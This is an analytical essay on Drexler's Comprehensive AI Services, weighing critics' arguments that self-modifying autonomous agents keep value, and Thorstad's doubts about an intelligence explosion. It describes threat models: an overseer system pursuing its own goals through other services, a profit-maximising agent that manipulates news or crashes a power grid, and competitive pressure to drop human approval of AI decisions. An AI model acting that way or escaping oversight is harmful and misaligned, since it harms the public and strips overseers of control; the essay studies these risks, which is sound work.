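Self-driving cars are a harder case because they are agents that have to plan and act in a changing world. Drexler points out that developers collect the cars' experience centrally, use it to train new software, and distribute that software to all the cars, instead of having each car learn as it drives. When he wrote the report, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with the hardware for this.

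If *N* cars share their experience, they gather it *N* times as fast as one car would, and each bears only 1/*N* of the cost of training. If a hazard turns up once in 10 million miles and each car drives 10,000 miles a year, a car that learned only from its own driving would meet the hazard about once in a thousand years. A fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it about a hundred times a year, and the developers could correct the software after the first few cases. They could also test the correction before any car relied on it, whereas a car that rewrote its own software on the road would be testing each change with passengers inside.

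This is one of the strongest parts of Drexler's case, since it gives developers a commercial reason to keep the learning process outside the agent even if they don't care about AI risk. A self-modifying car that learned only from its own driving would drive worse than a fixed car trained on the whole fleet's experience. As Drexler specifies, the advantage depends on having many agents that do similar work. An agent that manages one unusual factory has few others to learn from, and much of what it needs to know may be true only of that factory.

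### What it would take to put development inside the agent

Drexler thinks that a self-improving machine only seems simpler than an AI development process because it is easier to imagine, since drawing a boundary around a complicated system doesn't simplify its contents. To improve itself without limit, the agent would have to do everything an automated AI laboratory does, including inventing algorithms, designing networks, assembling training data and working out whether the result was better.

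Unlike the laboratory, the agent would also have to combine all these functions tightly in one system that operates on its own and pursues goals in the world. Drexler concludes that a self-transforming agent is strictly harder to build than an equally capable development process. He argues that this holds even if we assume a machine learning breakthrough that makes the agent easy to build, because we may then assume the same breakthrough for the services.

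He also thinks the extra difficulty would bring the agent no benefit. A product that designs aircraft doesn't need the machinery for developing AI, and including it would be a burden. Development may take enormous amounts of computing for a few weeks, while the finished product needs far less for each use. Keeping the two separate lets one round of development serve millions of uses.

Separate components are also easier to check. Engineers can test a vision component on its own and reuse it in several products. If one system proposes a design, an independent system can check it for flaws, a third can offer a rival design, and others can try to break it. When a single agent produces, evaluates and installs its own changes, an error in its judgement can affect both the change and the evaluation. A designer could add outside evaluators, but that would bring back much of the structure of separate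 systems that the agent was supposed to replace.

Drexler makes a better case for the added difficulty than for the lack of any gain in performance. He shows that both arrangements have to perform the same functions, but one could do so faster or better than the other. Separate systems that work together have to pass information to each other, and some of it may get lost. By 2019, systems that developers trained as a whole, without dividing the task into parts by hand, had made what Drexler calls "startling advances" in areas such as games and movement. He expected broad systems to have distinct components anyway, because their tasks are diverse. That is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but he doesn't measure how a tightly integrated system would compare with a well-organised pool of services.

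### Why services should come first

Drexler's argument about order starts from the classic story, in which a program becomes good at improving AI, uses this skill to gain many other superhuman abilities, and only then works out how to take over the world. Techniques for improving AI must therefore exist before the all-round superhuman agent does. Drexler asks what developers would do with those techniques in the meantime.

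Suppose a laboratory creates a program that designs training methods better than its staff can. The staff could use it straight away on the next translation system, coding assistant and chip design, because they already have the data, tests and tools for these. They could also try to build it into an autonomous agent that keeps redesigning itself, but they would first have to solve all the problems of integration. The ordinary uses are easier and bring in money sooner. The staff would also have experience of applying the program's weaker predecessors to particular jobs. By the time anyone finished the agent, the laboratory would have gone through several generations of better services.

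The argument implies that self-modifying agents lose value as they become easier to build, because the same advances also improve AI services. A better method of designing AI systems helps developers build such an agent, but existing services can use the method first. By the time someone builds the agent, those services would already provide superintelligent design, planning and advice, so the agent would have much less to add.

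Drexler writes that such services "will (or readily could)" come before self-modifying agents. His argument supports quite well the claim that the technology would readily allow this order, but whether services will come first depends on what developers choose. A developer who wanted an agent for its own sake might try to build one directly. Drexler says that his model partly describes AI development and partly recommends a course for it, and he suggests guidelines asking developers to keep to the services approach. There would be less need for these guidelines if incentives were certain to keep developers on that course.

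It also matters how long it takes to get from a technique for improving AI to a self-improving agent. Ten years would give services time to spread through the economy. If it takes a weekend, services will still come first, but most people will have nothing comparable when the agent appears. Turning a model into an agent can be fairly quick, since developers may only have to build a harness around it. But a harness alone doesn't let the agent redesign its own learning without limit, so the kind of agent Drexler has in mind could take much longer.

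### How much an agent would add

The claim about value is easiest to see as a subtraction:

marginal value of the agent = *V*(services + agent) − *V*(services)

*V* is the value of a set of systems to a particular buyer. Suppose an agent would be worth 100 to a company that had no other AI, and that services already provide 95 of that 100. With both, the company gets 100, so the agent adds only 5, even though its capabilities are the same in both cases.

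The next table extends the example over time. All the numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the agent can't do anything for the company beyond the original 100.

| Stage | Services alone | Services plus agent | What the agent adds | Cost of building the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 100 | 90 | 300 |
| Middle | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Late | 95 | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The agent gets thirty times cheaper and is still never worth building, because its added value falls along with its cost. Drexler expects this pattern, but it depends on how fast the cost and the added value fall. If the cost in the late stage were 2 rather than 10, the company would gain 3 by building the agent, even though services already did nearly everything. Low marginal value therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody will build one. Drexler's wording allows for this, since he calls the incentives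 "remarkably small" rather than nonexistent.

The calculation should also include possible harm. Suppose the late agent would bring a company a gain of 5, but costs 2 to build and carries a risk equivalent to a loss of 10. Building it is clearly a net loss for the world as a whole. But if nine tenths of the harm would fall on other people, the company counts only 1 of the 10 and still comes out ahead by 2. Drexler's argument is about what buyers have reason to want, which may include things that are bad for everyone else.

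A more basic objection is that the table treats the agent as a substitute for services. An agent might make the services more valuable, as a good manager makes a team more productive. If the two together were worth 130, the agent would add 35 in the late stage instead of 5. Drexler would reply that management is also a service, so the pool could provide it without a self-modifying agent. His critics doubt that the pool could do this equally well. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with him, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions.

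### What has to be true for services to be enough

The figure of 95 stands for several assumptions about the world, and the agent becomes more valuable if any of them fails.

For AI services to suffice, work has to divide into tasks that separate systems can do well. Drexler considers curing cancer, which writers on AI risk have used as an example of a dangerous goal for a superintelligent agent. Biomedical research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients. Different people already do these jobs, and Drexler can't imagine developers training one generic system to do all of them as a single task. He adds that the knowledge divides too, since a chemist can learn organic chemistry without waiting for a colleague to learn financial management.

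He also cites a Google translation system with thousands of small networks, or "experts". A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them, and the design allowed the model's capacity to grow about a thousandfold. This is good evidence that specialisation is efficient. But it isn't evidence that the specialists should be separate services, because Google trained all the experts together as parts of one model, and an agent could contain specialists in the same way.

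Services can replace a self-modifying agent only if coordinating them uses up little of the value they provide. Drexler treats coordination as another service, and he expects a mature pool of services to have an interface so smooth that a client wouldn't notice how many systems were involved. Getting services to work together on a long project is harder than finding the right ones, because they have to share what they have learned, detect conflicts between their plans and settle on next steps. Finding them probably won't be the obstacle, since one search method could already pick the hundred closest matches out of more than 10 million candidates within milliseconds, and the Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If coordination used up 20 of the 95 in the example, services would deliver 75, and an agent that avoided this loss would add 25.

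The buyer also needs access to the services. Drexler expects AI ability to be widespread, because any design that works can run in many copies and do many different jobs. He finds it hard to imagine one system in a box being more capable than all the AI outside it. But he accepts that fast progress might put one developer far ahead. In that case, a company that couldn't buy the leader's services wouldn't benefit from them.

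The marginal value of an agent therefore differs from buyer to buyer. It may be 5 for a company with full access to services. A government under an export ban, or a criminal whom every provider turns away, might get only 20 from the services still available, so the same agent would add 80. The people with the worst access would then have the strongest motive to build an agent. They might lack the means, since according to Drexler the same development process produces both the services and the technology for such agents. But techniques can leak or become cheap, and an outsider could then build an agent without ever having had good services.

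### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts an awkward consequence of the subsumption argument. If services can build any AI system that someone asks for, they can also build a self-modifying agent with dangerous goals. Excellent AI services therefore make such agents easier to create. He expects people to build them, partly out of scientific curiosity, unless somebody prevents it.

Preventing unsafe agents is harder because, according to Drexler, there is no clear difference between them and safe services. He describes AGI as a branch off the path that leads from automated research to comprehensive services. A developer could take that branch gradually, by giving a stable agent a longer memory, then a broader task, then permission to adjust its own training. No single change would obviously turn the service into an unsafe agent. He concludes that safety researchers need to learn much more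 about what makes a system dangerous, so that developers know how far they can safely go.

Services could also do a lot of harm without any self-modifying agent. Drexler warns that they could make people with bad intentions more powerful. They could also threaten jobs, privacy and military security unintentionally, because a service that helps one person may harm another. AI was already helping companies make games more addictive and choose messages for their appeal regardless of truth, and he foresees much more capable systems that please the people they harm.

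Drexler thinks developers could learn to recognise and avoid arrangements in which services together start to behave like an agent, and that such behaviour would be easier to manage than a hostile agent that rewrites itself. This is his judgement, and he says the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study.

In his view, the same services could help people deal with all these dangers. They could predict which actions people would object to, look for flaws in new systems and advise on how to build agents safely. He argues separately that a well-prepared world could keep later hostile agents contained. He therefore says that services mitigate the problem of controlling AGI but don't solve it. He considers the problem particularly difficult when people deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals in the world, such as making as much money as possible.

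## Why autonomous agents might keep their value

Most of Drexler's critics accept that AI services could become very capable before anyone builds a self-transforming agent, but they doubt that the agent would then have as little to add as he suggests. Some argue that a system does better when it can act without waiting for people. Others think that one general system would outperform a collection of narrow ones, or that an agent could make its owner rich even if nobody needed it for useful work.

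These are all reasons to want agents, and Drexler expects people to use many of them, as long as they are stable and have defined tasks. His claim is about agents that modify themselves without a fixed limit. To refute it, a critic has to show that buyers would pay extra for an agent because it can change how it learns and decides.

### Acting without waiting for approval

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues against an older proposal that resembles Drexler's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a "tool". Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows people the answer, while an agent acts on it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

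Branwen replies that people who ask for directions want to be at their destination, so a car that takes them there is worth more than a map. Having a person approve each action also slows the system down, which matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a company takes an hour to answer a supplier's offer, because its software spends 30 minutes comparing prices and a manager spends another 30 checking the result. If the software becomes ten times faster, the company answers in 33 minutes, and the manager's check takes up 91% of that time. Even infinitely fast software would only halve the original hour, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. To answer in less than 30 minutes, the company would have to speed up the manager's check or drop it.

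The manager's input may also stop improving the decisions. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from their programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Even an organisation that wants to keep people involved may struggle to do so. Branwen notes that the US Air Force has found it very hard to recruit enough people to oversee its drones.

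Drexler accepts much of this for what he calls tactical decisions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares within milliseconds. He expects competition to lead people to hand those decisions to AI. But he thinks strategic decisions are different, because their quality matters more than their speed. People can choose a plan slowly and let machines carry it out quickly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for an immediate counterattack. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a list of excellent options, and someone in a hurry can pick one on instinct.

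Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, expects competition to remove people from strategy too. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one system's advice or on how another carries it out. The remaining systems would merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

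The chess example only partly supports Ngo. Everyone knows what winning at chess means, so once the program plays better than the person, the person has nothing to contribute. A company's owners may disagree about how much risk to take or how to treat their staff, and better forecasts wouldn't settle this. Drexler's answer is therefore strongest for the few decisions with unclear aims, and much weaker for the thousands of routine decisions a company makes every day, where the aim is clear and checking adds little.

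*Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool might lead people to build an agent. If someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything they control, and the most powerful thing they control may be the AI itself. The post concludes that the best plan might be to let the AI act, and mentions that the AI could improve itself. But a planner that considered the downsides might equally recommend a stable agent, and the user could reject the plan.

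Removing the approval step makes a system more autonomous, but doesn't require the system to modify itself. The purchasing software in the example could negotiate with suppliers all year without anyone's permission and still run the same model in December as in January. Branwen's point about speed is a good argument for agents, but it barely affects Drexler's claim about self-modification.

### Choosing what to learn from

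Branwen's other argument comes closer to that claim. He argues that agents are more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because a system learns better when it can choose its own data, computations and experiments.

Suppose engineers want to find the temperature at which a component fails. If they test temperatures at random, they need roughly 1/ε tests to narrow the answer to a fraction ε of the range. If they instead use each result to choose the next test, they can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it, which takes only about log₂(1/ε) tests. Getting within 1% then takes about 7 tests instead of 100, and getting within 0.1% takes about 10 instead of 1,000. Branwen cites these two rates for a toy problem. The benefit is smaller in ordinary experiments, though he reports that adaptive designs can still beat an equal division of the sample by 50%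 or more.

He finds the same kind of choice throughout machine learning. Networks can select which parts of an image to examine and how long to work on a difficult input. Other programs choose training examples, adjust how quickly a network learns, or design the network. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game contained.

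Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The argument has the same form as Drexler's claim that a comprehensive pool of services can do whatever an agent can, since the pool can include agents. In both cases, one option can do at least as much because it includes the other. Neither argument shows which option is cheaper or works better in practice.

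The best answer to the examples is that the choosing mostly happens during development. Branwen imagines a company that lets customers upload a dataset and state how much each kind of error would cost them. A large network then uses what it learned from thousands of earlier requests to search for a suitable design, and the customer uses the result. This is very close to what Drexler means by a service that develops new services. AlphaGo also fits Drexler's account, because it didn't need to keep learning during its matches. Branwen shows that active learning is valuable for developing AI systems, but the finished product may not need it.

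In *Book Review*, his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander asks whether this separation can last. People constantly decide where to look, which books to read and whose advice to seek. AI had by then solved difficult problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, but Alexander wonders whether systems that can do so will eventually outperform those that can't.

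Autonomous agents may well keep their value, but an agent can make its own choices within a bounded task. An AI research assistant that decides which documents to read next acts like an agent until the job is done. It can then deliver its report and start the next job with the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network behaves).

Learning in use would add more value if developers couldn't reproduce the agent's surroundings in advance. Branwen notes that a robot arm making random movements would almost never grip anything, so it has to try its best idea, learn from the result and try again. A manufacturer can let the arm do this in a laboratory before selling it, but can't train it this way on a material nobody has seen yet. So a buyer has some reason to want an arm that keeps learning, though learning to grip by a fixed method falls far short of redesigning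 the method.

### One general system or many narrow ones

In 2019, Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate programs, and Alexander saw no reason to combine them. He compared them to machines that replace human muscles. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build a separate machine for each, such as a car, a crane and a gun.

Alexander is less sure about work that needs common sense. An AI planning a country's defence against a nuclear attack would have very few past examples to train on. People handle such problems by drawing on thousands of unrelated things they know about the world. Alexander says Drexler agrees that some tasks would need a system with a broad picture of the world that can learn as it goes, but insists that such a system could still be a service. Alexander leaves open whether Drexler is right. He expects pressure to build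 agents anyway, because an AI that only suggests plans to people would be less effective, and says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

Ngo gives more specific reasons to doubt that narrow services would be enough. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, essays and years of background reading. This impression changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments, because writing was part of how he came to understand them.

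Ngo accepts that systems can have parts, but he objects to requiring that people be able to say what each part does and how it communicates with the others. Systems that learned their own internal organisation were already outperforming systems that people had divided up by hand. He adds that if the parts don't need to have tasks that people recognise, we could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the brain as a whole would be as dangerous as ever. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it might be wasteful to build those faculties separately into hundreds of services. A single system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also avoid retraining.

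Ngo therefore sees a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Weak services would need an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans to assign their work. If the overseer had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Drexler replies to arguments of this kind by questioning whether one system should be trained on everything. A car's computer might hold a witty conversation and drive skilfully, but he finds it implausible that training both abilities together would be the best way to get them. In 2017, researchers still had trouble transferring what a system had learned from one game to similar games. Drexler also argues that separate parts can make a system more general. Children rarely chase balls onto the road but often chase them in playgrounds,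 so a car may drive more safely if it can use a model of human behaviour learned outside driving. He allows such parts to share internal representations, so his services need not be as isolated as Ngo's essay example suggests.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. For example, one system could plan the next month of a project, another could carry out the plan, and a third could check the results before planning begins again. This limits how far ahead any system has to act, but it may also lose information each month, such as a half-formed suspicion left out of the handover notes. Whether an agent is worth having for long projects depends heavily on how much is lost, which neither Ngo nor Drexler measures.

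Other readers of Drexler's report have suggested that the better approach to a task changes over time. Engineers would first handle a difficult task by connecting several specialised systems. Once they had enough data and computing power, a single trained system would do it better, and the engineers would start combining systems for a harder task. In that case, every task could first be done by combined services, and single systems could later replace them for most tasks.

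### What general models changed

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Developers have since built general models that use the same weights to translate, write code and draw up plans. Users mostly switch between these tasks by changing the instructions. On this point, Ngo's expectation that many tasks would share the same faculties was more accurate than Alexander's picture of separate programs.

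In 2023, Drexler revisited his report and acknowledged the change. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but now wrote that one general technology could provide many of them. He argued that this helped his case in one respect, because adapting a general model to a particular job is easier than building a narrow system from scratch. Developers can adapt a general model with further training or just a well-written prompt.

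Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than equally capable services. These models showed that a single system could have a very wide range of abilities, and he wrote that general agents might be more directly accessible than people had thought.

He kept his view of such agents' value, saying he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an arrangement of task-focused systems. He attributed much of the interest in unitary agents to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of imagining AI as a person. He now described the alternative as an "open agency", in which systems have separate roles, such as proposing plans and criticising them. The services people use directly might come to do everything a well-behaved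 general agent would, but the structure behind them would be easier to inspect and correct.

Drexler was wrong about how developers would divide up abilities, but largely right that they would separate learning from use. A company can train a general model, release a fixed version and let millions of customers use it for tasks that end. Since general models can do such bounded work, Ngo's further step from shared faculties to the kind of agent people usually worry about doesn't automatically follow.

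General models have also reduced the need for self-modification, which neither side emphasised in 2019. A user can put a few examples or a company's handbook into a model's instructions, and the model can often do the new task without any change to its weights. An agent can also keep notes and read them later. These methods provide part of what Ngo wanted, which was a system that could pick up new tasks without retraining. A model may not be able to learn a really new skill from notes, but users have less reason to pay for an agent that rewrites itself when these methods cover the tasks they need.

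The change in cost weakens Drexler's argument. A general model provides most of the abilities in advance, which could make an agent cheap enough to be worth building even if the agent adds very little to existing services. This applies mainly to ordinary agents rather than self-modifying ones, since a harness doesn't give a model a reliable way to redesign its own learning.

### Profits that come from other people

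So far, the argument has treated value as useful work. One reader of Drexler's 2023 update objected that even if AI services could do everything the productive economy needs, an individual might still want an agent that brings in money by any available means, with little or no supervision. The agent would earn some of that money by providing goods and services that people want, and would move the rest from other people's accounts to the owner's.

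Drexler himself had described an alarming version of this case, in which a system learns by trial and error, has full access to the internet and other AI services, and aims to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make sure they do. Drexler offers the example as a warning about reckless design, but it also shows why someone might pay for such a system.

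In the earlier illustration, services already provide 95 and the agent adds 5. The agent costs 2 to build and carries a risk equivalent to a loss of 10, of which the company bears a tenth. Suppose the agent also takes 30 from other people, for instance by out-trading them. All the figures are invented.

| | What the company counts | What everyone together gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work the agent adds | +5 | +5 |
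| Money it takes from others | +30 | 0 |
| Cost of building it | −2 | −2 |
| Expected harm | −1 | −10 |
| Total | +32 | −7 |

The 30 is not in the right-hand column because the company gains it at somebody else's expense. Services already do nearly all the useful work, and the agent is a net loss for the world, but the company still has a strong reason to build it. Drexler's claim about marginal value could therefore be true for society as a whole but not for some owners of agents.

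Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help only in some cases. Without the transfer of 30, the company gains 5 − 2 = 3 before paying for any harm, so a law that made it pay for more than 30% of the expected harm of 10 would stop it from building the agent. With the transfer, it gains 33 and would build the agent even if it had to pay for all 10. The law would then also have to prevent the transfer, for example by banning the kind of trading that produced it.

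Competition might reduce the transfer as well. If every investor has excellent trading services, there are fewer careless people to take money from, and other services can look for fraud. This is probably the best reply for Drexler, but competition can also lead more firms to build the agents. If two rivals each build one to take 30 from the other, the gains cancel out. Both still have a reason to build, because a firm without an agent loses 30 to a rival that has one.

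The case for self-modification is stronger in a market than in most of the earlier examples. A trading strategy often stops working once others copy it, so an agent that can quickly change its methods may have an advantage. Its owner also has good reason not to share what it learns, whereas Drexler's argument for training a whole fleet of cars together depends on sharing. A commenter on Alexander's review predicted that trading systems would be the first to become agents, since financial companies already used programs that keep learning while they work.

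However, a firm can keep its secrets without letting the agent rewrite itself. It could collect each day's trades, train a new version overnight, test it on past data and install it in the morning. A self-modifying agent would be worth more only if updating sooner raised profits enough to outweigh the risk of installing untested changes. That may be true in some markets, but a firm could get many of the gains in the table from an agent that stays the same between releases.

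### What buyers are paying for

Companies want to sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand for AI that can act. The critics were right to expect this demand, but it doesn't measure marginal value in Drexler's sense. Measuring that would require comparing companies that use agents with similar companies that use the same models for bounded tasks, with people or ordinary software connecting the steps. If the companies using agents did much better, that would show that acting over long periods is worth paying for. The number of companies using agents can't show this, because a company may buy an agent for a job it would otherwise have given to a service.

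Demand for agents is even weaker evidence about self-modification, since buyers may be just as happy with agents whose makers upgrade them. Products that alter their own weights during use would be more relevant, but not all of them would count against Drexler. For many years, some email programs have adjusted the weights in their spam filters as users mark messages as junk. Such a filter learns a single task by a rule its developers chose, and it doesn't direct its own development.

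A product would count against Drexler's view only if it chose its own changes to how it learns or decides, and customers preferred it to an equally capable agent that its maker retrains. High sales of such products would be strong evidence that self-modification has a value that services can't easily replace. If nobody sold them, that would be weaker evidence for Drexler's view, because the technology might be too immature or the legal risk too high.

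Customers have a practical reason to be wary of agents that modify themselves. If a hospital spends six months testing such an agent, the agent may have become a different system by the time anyone relies on it. The hospital could repeat the tests after every change, but the agent would then have to wait for approval and lose much of its speed advantage.

Military buyers might accept more risk, since a slow response could lose a war. In another reply to Drexler's update, a reader argued that these buyers will want a single agent that keeps the whole situation in view and coordinates its actions on every front faster than a group of services could. But the reader thought that self-modification would hardly matter in such a conflict, except in psychological warfare, because a war provides limited data to learn from and a system somewhat more intelligent than people might already make the best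 possible use of it.

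## Why self-improvement might slow down

Drexler and most of his critics expect AI to make AI research much faster, but disagree about which kind of system would do the work. Thorstad doubts that the research would keep accelerating, whichever kind of system did it. He grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but he argues that there is no good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires.

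### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In Bostrom's much faster model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

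Growth can be very fast for a while and then level off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a forecast of about 11 billion people in 2100. He concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion needs evidence that rapid growth will last, not just that it has started. He also thinks this evidence should be very strong because the prediction is so unusual.

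That is a fair demand of the hypothesis as Thorstad states it. But AI research could go much faster than it did under human researchers, perhaps for several years, without producing a thousandfold gain in anything. Thorstad separates the hypothesis from weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. His arguments therefore count most against the versions of the explosion that predict the fastest growth.

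### Why good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and bite at anything, but the last ones are deep and wary. In the 1950s, for example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the US. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

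The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. They split growth into two terms:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom et al. found in case after case that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the rate of improvement stayed roughly constant, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to about an eighteenth. Thorstad gives the period as 1971 to 2014, which implies that research productivity halved about every ten years.

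The result depends on measuring growth in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why that should be the benchmark. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds 10 units to a crop's yield every year. That is 10% growth when the yield is 100 but only 5% when it is 200, so by this measure the team has become half as productive, even though its annual gain hasn't changed. In chips, the number of transistors that each researcher adds has risen enormously, but each doubling now takes more research effort.

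The study is good evidence that sustaining a steady percentage rate of progress can take ever more effort, and that this has been true of the hardware AI runs on. It doesn't show how quickly better learning algorithms get harder to find. Falling productivity also doesn't mean that progress has to slow down. Chips kept improving for four decades because the industry kept adding researchers. People had to train and pay those researchers, whereas in a feedback loop, better AI would supply more and better researchers by itself. Bloom and colleagues measured how fast the problems got harder, but an explosion also depends on how fast the research workforce grows in response.

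Thorstad accepts that artificial researchers would avoid one cause of falling research productivity, which is that each new generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. But he argues that researchers, whether human or artificial, make the easier discoveries first and are left with harder ones. This seems right, and many people who expect an intelligence explosion build falling research productivity into their own models. Thorstad says explicitly that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, which leaves open how much research AI could do.

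### More computing power, less than proportionally more intelligence

Thorstad next argues that even fast growth in computing power might not produce fast growth in intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each area, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

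The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because players' strength is measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points per decade is improving linearly in points but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Linear progress can also reach an important threshold, as it did when chess programs passed the best human players. The survey does show that nobody can infer a growth rate for intelligence from a chart of computing power.

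Computing power also has physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit can overheat it. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into obstacles like these eventually and slow down, at least while people look for a way around them. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end eventually, but it could end a little above human ability or far beyond it.

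### Gaps in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Chalmers's induction depends on the thesis that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing their successors. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only modestly greater than an average person's but led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did. These good objections leave the thesis without much support, but they don't show that it is false.

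Bostrom's argument works only if the difficulty of improving AI, which he calls recalcitrance, stays low. His reasons for expecting this include faster hardware, larger datasets and refinements to a simulated brain. Thorstad finds these plausible sources of progress, but argues that Bostrom doesn't show that any of them would carry a system far beyond human level. A single brilliant insight could, but Thorstad thinks that suggesting one might turn up only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

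Bostrom derives growth that reaches infinity by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as fast as intelligence rises. He bases this on Moore's law, supposing that the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence didn't double along with the hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

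The first half of this reply weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled more than 21 times. If research effort rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose that intelligence kept pace with chip density, and that a system twice as intelligent could do twice as much research. Each doubling would then double the supply of effort but raise the effort needed for the next doubling by only about 14%, so the doublings would come faster and faster. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore has to rest on the second half of the reply, that intelligence lags behind hardware, and on whatever keeps AI from turning extra intelligence into extra progress.

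### When one stage stays slow

Bottlenecks could slow self-improvement. Suppose a research project has ten consecutive stages that each take a week. If AI speeds up nine of them but the tenth, perhaps manufacturing a new chip, still takes a week, the whole project will still take at least a week.

| Speed of the nine stages | Time for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 weeks | 1× |
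| 2 times faster | 5.5 weeks | 1.8× |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 weeks | 5.3× |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 weeks | 9.2× |
| Instantaneous | 1 week | 10× |

Amdahl's law applies here too, so the one slow stage limits the gain to tenfold. Thorstad uses the same numbers for the components of an algorithm, and adds that mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time. If even one necessary process is hard to speed up, it may limit the speed of the whole loop.

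Growth economists call such a process a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, model an economy in which every task is essential. How far extra output of one task can make up for a shortage of another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of one thing can't replace another. If AI made a set of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by:

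(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value the two economists prefer. If AI made a third of the economy infinitely productive, which is their rough figure for all cognitive work, output would rise by less than 20%.

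These numbers are very sensitive to σ. For the same third of the economy, output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the freed workers would produce in their next jobs.

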